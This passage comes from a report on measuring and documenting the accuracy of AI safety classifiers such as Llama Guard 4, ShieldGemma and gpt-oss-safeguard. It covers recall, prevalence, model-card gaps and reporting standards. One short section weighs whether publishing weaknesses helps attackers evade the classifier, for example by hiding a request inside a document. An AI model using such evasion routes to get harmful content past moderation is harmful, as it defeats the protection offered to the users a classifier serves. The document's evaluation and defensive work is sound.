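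Repeated messages can also distort recall. Suppose 1,000 people each send one threat and the classifier blocks 900. If each blocked person sends the same message again and the classifier blocks it again, recall per message rises from 90% to 1,800/1,900, or 94.7%, although the same 100 threats got through. The company can avoid this by also measuring recall per person or per conversation.

A shadow deployment measures accuracy on real traffic but can't show these reactions, because it blocks nothing. The company should draw one labelled sample before launch and another some weeks after, using the same bands and labelling rule. Other things will also change between the two samples, so comparing them won't isolate the classifier's effect. Turning on blocking for a random half of users would give a cleaner comparison, if the company can accept temporarily leaving the other half without it.

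### When to measure again

Several events should prompt a new measurement:

- a new version of the classifier, or any change to its prompt, policies, threshold or input text
- a new version of the assistant's language model, if the classifier reads its replies or activations
- a change in what the reviewers count as a violation
- a new language, product, customer group or input type
- a marked change in the flag rate, the distribution of scores or the mix of input types
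- a serious miss that a user or employee discovers

Automatically monitoring the flag rate isn't enough to detect a drop in recall. If the classifier's recall fell from 90% to 45%, the support assistant's daily flags would drop from 30,870 to 30,420, a change of 1.5% that ordinary variation could easily hide. A weekly review of 1,500 random flags would be more sensitive, since the expected number of violations in the sample would fall from about 44 to 22. But that number would also fall if fewer people sent threats, so the company would still need to label unflagged messages to find the cause. It should also label unflagged messages on a fixed schedule, because a new kind of violation that the classifier scores low may not trigger any alarm.

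If only the prompt or threshold has changed, the company can measure accuracy again without new labels by running the new configuration on the messages it has already labelled. It can keep their original weights, because those depend on how it chose the messages, not on the new scores. But if it used those messages to choose the new prompt, it needs a fresh sample to test that prompt.

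## What should developers report so that others can judge whether a score applies?

The support company could correct the developer's recall from 90% to 77.5% only because it knew the classifier's recall on direct and indirect requests separately. If it had known only the 90% figure, it would have had to start by labelling its own traffic. A company can use a published score unchanged if its deployment matches the test, correct the score by calculation, or reject it and run a new test. Each option requires different information from the developer.

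### Information for matching a test

To use a score unchanged, a company has to copy the developer's test configuration. It needs the exact prompt template and policy text, the number of policies per call, the model version, the output format, the reasoning effort and any limit on input length. It also needs to know how the developer counted refusals and unreadable replies.

Developers should report the policy text for each harm category, not only the category's name. ShieldGemma covers four kinds of harm, but the user AmenRa pointed out in a Hugging Face thread, *Policy rules definition*, that the technical report and model card contained only the hate speech policy. Outsiders therefore didn't have the text they needed to repeat Google's tests for the other three harms. The developers then added the missing policies to the cards for all three model sizes.

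Two short definitions of the same category can also conflict. IBM Research's model card *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* (April 2026) defines violence as content that "promotes or depicts physical harm". IBM's documentation for the Granite Guardian family describes it as content that promotes physical, mental or sexual harm. A customer who reports that a courier punched him depicts physical harm without promoting it, so his message fits only the first definition. A company that copied the wrong definition into its prompt would be testing a different rule.

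The threshold is just as important to report. Google's model card for ShieldGemma lists an "Optimal F1", which normally means the highest F1 that any threshold achieves on the test set, but it doesn't list the threshold. A company using the model therefore can't reproduce the score, and its own F1 will probably be lower because it has to choose a threshold before it knows the correct labels.

Other reports can also copy such a score without its label. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists F1 scores for ShieldGemma-9B of 82.1% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset and 69.4% on ToxicChat. These match Google's optimal F1 scores of 0.821 and 0.694, and the figures for the 27-billion-parameter version match too, so Qwen's team probably copied them from Google. Qwen's table labels them only as F1 scores, without the word "optimal".

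When developers publish no settings, testers have to choose their own. *PGuard* (2026) calibrated two rival guardrails itself because official settings were unavailable, so their scores partly reflect that calibration. It also counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe. In a multilingual comparison in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averages 78.9 when that label counts as unsafe and 87.1 when it counts as safe.

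### Information for correcting a score

For each input type, developers should report how many harmful and how many harmless items they tested, and how many of each the classifier flagged. These counts are all a company needs for most corrections. From them it can calculate recall, the false positive rate, the test's prevalence, precision at its own prevalence and a margin of error, and apply the transport formula, none of which it can do from F1 alone.

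Google's card for ShieldGemma 2, the image classifier, is a rare example of a developer reporting prevalence. Google tested about 500 images per policy, of which 39% were violations for sexual content, 67% for dangerous content and 32% for violence. If the first two figures in each result are precision and recall, as the numbers suggest, the false positive rate is

F = πR(1 − precision) / (precision × (1 − π))

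with π for prevalence and R for recall, as before.

| Policy | Prevalence | Precision | Recall | Implied false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexually explicit content | 39% | 87.6% | 89.7% | 8.1% |
| Dangerous content | 67% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 8.6% |
| Violence and gore | 32% | 80.3% | 90.4% | 10.4% |

Precision is 8 points higher for dangerous content than for sexual content, mainly because the test contained more dangerous content. The false positive rate is no lower. The sample size also helps readers judge the score. Only about 165 of the images in the dangerous content test were harmless, so the 8.6% false positive rate has a margin of error of about 4 points.

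The model card for Llama Guard 4, Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, has the opposite gap. Meta reports recall of 69%, a false positive rate of 11% and an F1 of 61% on English responses, but not the prevalence. A reader can estimate it by rearranging the formula for F1:

π / (1 − π) = F1 × F / (2R − F1 × (1 + R))

This gives a prevalence of about 16% for English and 10% to 11% for Meta's multilingual and image tests. These estimates are rough because Meta averages each metric over 13 harm categories, and the formula doesn't strictly hold for averages. Meta could have made this calculation unnecessary by reporting the prevalence.

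Besides precision and prevalence, the developer should publish the labelling rule, who applied it, how often the labellers agreed and whether borderline items were dropped. Precision and prevalence aren't enough to judge whether a score applies if the company using the classifier defines unsafe content differently.

The most useful addition is a file with one row per test item, containing its text, input type, label and the classifier's score. A company could use it to try another threshold, relabel the items under its own rule or check which harmful items a second classifier also misses. If the text is too dangerous to publish, the company can still try other thresholds using the rest of the file.

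The developer should also give the counts for several equivalent wordings of the prompt, since the margin of error doesn't cover variation between prompts.

### Information for rejecting a score

A developer should report where the test inputs came from, when people wrote or collected them, whether any were in the classifier's training data, and which configurations it did and didn't test. A company can then see quickly if the test doesn't cover its case. The dates matter because an old test can't include newer kinds of attack, and a later classifier may have been trained on it.

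Some developers already state such limits well. Meta says it tested Llama Guard 4 mostly on prompts with a few images, usually three, and that performance may differ with many more. IBM says that it has trained and tested Granite Guardian only on English and that custom risk definitions "require testing". OpenAI's report on gpt-oss-safeguard includes a table of results in 14 languages, but notes that they come from exam questions in a chat setting and don't directly assess classification. Without that caveat, a reader could take the table as evidence that the classifier works in Swahili.

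### Five classifiers compared

This table compares the model cards for Llama Guard 4, ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian 4.1 with the technical reports for Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. Google and IBM have published separate papers, which may fill some of the gaps.

| Item | Llama Guard 4 | ShieldGemma | Qwen3Guard | Granite Guardian 4.1 | gpt-oss-safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
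| Prompt template | On a separate page | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not for the tests |
| Policy text | Yes | Yes, since the thread | Yes | Yes, but not which text each test used | No |
| Policies per call | All categories in the template | One, according to Google's replies to users | All categories | One | Several in one test, number not given |
| Threshold or mode | Not given | Best F1, value not given | Strict and loose modes | Yes/no verdict, with and without reasoning | Reasoning effort not given |
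| Input sources | In-house | Internal and public | Mostly public | Public | Internal and public |
| Prevalence | No | No | One in-house dataset | No | No |
| Recall and false positive rate | Both | Neither | Recall for some datasets, in a chart | Neither | Neither |
| Breakdown of results | Language and images | Dataset | Dataset and language | Dataset | Dataset |

None of the five documents gives the score of each test item or confidence intervals for its classification scores. The developers with internal tests also don't say when they collected the inputs.

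No developer's reporting is best on every item. Meta is the only developer here to report a false positive rate, but it describes its test set in the least detail. Its page *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains how operators can customise the category descriptions, but the model card has no results for customised ones. IBM Research publishes nearly everything needed to build a prompt, but doesn't say which of its definitions it used for the public safety benchmarks. It shows that the reasoning mode affects scores, with an F1 on ToxicChat of 0.78 without reasoning and 0.74 with it.

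OpenAI's omissions are the most serious of the five because gpt-oss-safeguard follows whatever policy the operator supplies. OpenAI's report leaves out both the internal policies and the short prompt used for ToxicChat, so a company that has the model still can't reproduce any of the tests.

Qwen's report comes closest to allowing a correction for prevalence. It lists 862 of 1,412 prompts and 2,019 of 4,038 responses as harmful in its in-house test on politically sensitive topics, but gives only F1 for that test.

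### What general standards ask for

Most of these reporting formats derive from model cards, short documents that describe a model, its intended uses and its test results. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) argue that model cards and their successors each cover only part of an evaluation. They sorted 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation practice into five groups, from design to publication, and interviewed people who use evaluations. They then built a tool that collects published results and shows what is missing.

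The tool covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lack at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or prompt template. Developers may have published some of these settings in documents that the tool doesn't read, so the true share could be lower. More worryingly, where more than one organisation reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. But for 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, only one organisation had reported a result, so no comparison was possible.

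Reuel and colleagues also replace the usual "model, benchmark, score" record with a hierarchical one that specifies the benchmark subset and the metric. This format would suit safety classifiers well, with input types as the subsets. A classifier's record would also need to include its policy text and threshold, which a general language model's record doesn't.

Official texts mention external validity more often than they explain how to report it. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice helps providers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers only the most advanced of these models, requires signatories to ensure that their model evaluations have external validity. Signatories must also report the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold, and update the report if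 developments "materially undermine the external validity" of the evaluations.

These are good requirements, but they would rarely help the support company. The Code's drafting chairs assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these obligations, and the reports go to the EU's AI Office, not to customers. A classifier that protects one of these providers' models can count as a safety mitigation under the Code, but most classifiers sold or released separately won't.

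The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary playbook for its risk management framework. According to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026), the playbook covers external validity and recommends documenting assumptions and responding to use outside validated conditions. The paper proposes a "Validity Case" that also states what happens when the evidence fails to support a claim, such as narrowing the permitted use or withdrawing the claim. A classifier's developer could do this by withdrawing a score when a new version makes it obsolete.

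NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, whose draft was open for comment until 31 March 2026, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge". NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results may rely on implicit assumptions, mix up different notions of performance or misstate uncertainty.

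These documents may still leave gaps in the guidance on safety classifiers. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document hosted by Singapore's AI safety institute for evaluators, excludes both safeguard testing and the interpretation of results.

### An entry for the support assistant's classifier

The developer in the running example could publish the following entry. Its details are invented where earlier examples didn't supply them.

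*Configuration.* The test used version 1.0 of the classifier with the published template and policy text. Each call contained one policy and one English message of up to 500 words. The classifier flags a message if its score is above 0.5. The developer chose this threshold on separate data before the test.

*Labels and inputs.* Two people applied the published policy to every item, and a third settled disagreements. The developer kept borderline items. Staff wrote or collected the items between January and March 2026, and none were in the training data.

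| Input type | Items | Flagged | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, direct request | 800 | 760 (95%) | 93% to 96% |
| Harmful, indirect request | 200 | 140 (70%) | 63% to 76% |
| Harmless, short question | 900 | 9 (1%) | 0.5% to 1.9% |
| Harmless, long complaint | 100 | 21 (21%) | 14% to 30% |

| Difference in the deployment | Status of the score |
| --- | --- |
| None, or only a different prevalence | Recall and the false positive rate apply |
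| Precision at another prevalence | Correct with Bayes' rule |
| Another mix of the four input types | Correct with the counts above, if accuracy within each type is stable |
| Another threshold | Recount from the published scores, though 1,000 harmless items can't establish a false positive rate below about 0.3% |
| A rule that allows insults, with the same classifier prompt | Relabel the 200 insults in the test |
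| Another policy, new wording, or several policies per call | Unknown |
| Screenshots, whole conversations, agent records or other languages | Unknown |
| A later version of the classifier | Unknown |

The entry would fit on a page. If the company ran the developer's policy as a single check, it could use the counts to estimate a recall of 77.5% and a false positive rate of 13% for its own mix of messages. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the check would produce 775 correct flags and about 130,000 false alarms a day, a precision of 0.6%. Correcting the headline figures only for prevalence gave a precision of 2.9%.

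The entry also shows the company, before it buys the classifier, that it can't yet estimate accuracy for its other policies, because the developer tested only one. The company would still need to check whether its complaints are like the developer's. Reynolds's projectibility audit would be a good place to record that judgement.

### Objections to fuller reporting

Publishing weaknesses could help people evade the classifier. From the entry above, an attacker could learn to hide a request inside a document. Publication adds less risk for the five classifiers in the comparison, because anyone can already download them and search for weaknesses privately. The risk is greater for a classifier that attackers can reach only through a product, where each failed attempt may get them banned. In that case, the developer could give customers the results by input type under a confidentiality agreement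 and publish only the configuration and overall counts. Similarly, under the EU Code, providers give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation but don't have to publish them.

Publishing test items creates another problem, since later classifiers may be trained on them. Liu searched training data and found a detector that had been trained on published test items. A developer can keep part of the test private and report results for both parts.

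Developers also can't test every configuration. Three templates, four policy counts, three levels of reasoning effort, two positions for the classifier and ten languages make 720 combinations. But a developer could test one standard configuration and then change one setting at a time, which takes only 18 runs. This would miss some interactions, such as a long policy list that causes trouble only in Yoruba, but it would still show which settings matter most. The developer can easily report that it didn't test the other 702 combinations.

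A stronger objection is that nobody reads long reports. Reuel and colleagues say that checklists are mentally demanding and duplicate work, and that this kind of documentation has not been widely adopted. Their tool therefore fills in records from existing sources where it can, accepts partial records, and has separate views for researchers and policy readers. For a classifier, evaluation software could produce the counts and the file of scores automatically, so people would only have to write the policy, the labelling rule and the list of untested conditions. The ShieldGemma thread also suggests that a document doesn't need many readers to be useful, since one person noticed that three policies were missing and everyone who later used the card benefited.

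### Duties of developers and deployers

The developer knows the test and the deployer knows the traffic, so neither can do the whole job.

| Subject | Developer | Deployer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Configuration | Publishes the tested one word for word | Lists every difference in its own |
| Input types | Publishes counts for each type | Estimates the mix among its own harmful and harmless messages |
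| Prevalence | States it for the test | Estimates it for live traffic |
| Labelling rule | Publishes the rule and the labels | Writes its own rule and relabels items where the two differ |
| Threshold | Gives the value, how it chose it and the scores | Chooses one based on the cost of misses and false alarms |
| Untested conditions | Lists them | Tests the ones it needs |
| Updates | Announces new versions and withdraws old scores | Measures again and reports serious failures to the developer |

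Either the developer or the deployer could run some tests, such as checking how the classifier performs with eight policies in one prompt. The developer should run the tests that many customers will need, because a single test then replaces hundreds. Hugging Face's page for Llama Guard 4 showed 76,428 downloads in one month, and if even a small fraction of those users repeated the same test, they would waste a lot of work. The deployer should test whatever is particular to its product, such as its refund policy.

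Deployers can realistically be expected to test a classifier only if they have the staff and data. In 2026, NIST published a draft method for organisations that want to build their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage process. Even with this method, a small company may be unable to label thousands of messages. It could ask the developer or an outside tester to run its policy on existing test items, or limit the classifier's automatic actions until there is evidence of how well it performs.

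Companies between the developer and the deployer should also report any changes they make to the classifier's prompt. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* discloses that the company's software package adds a short output instruction after the operator's policy, so that each reply ends with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". Without this disclosure, an operator who supplied OpenAI's exact prompt through the package would not know that the classifier received a different prompt.
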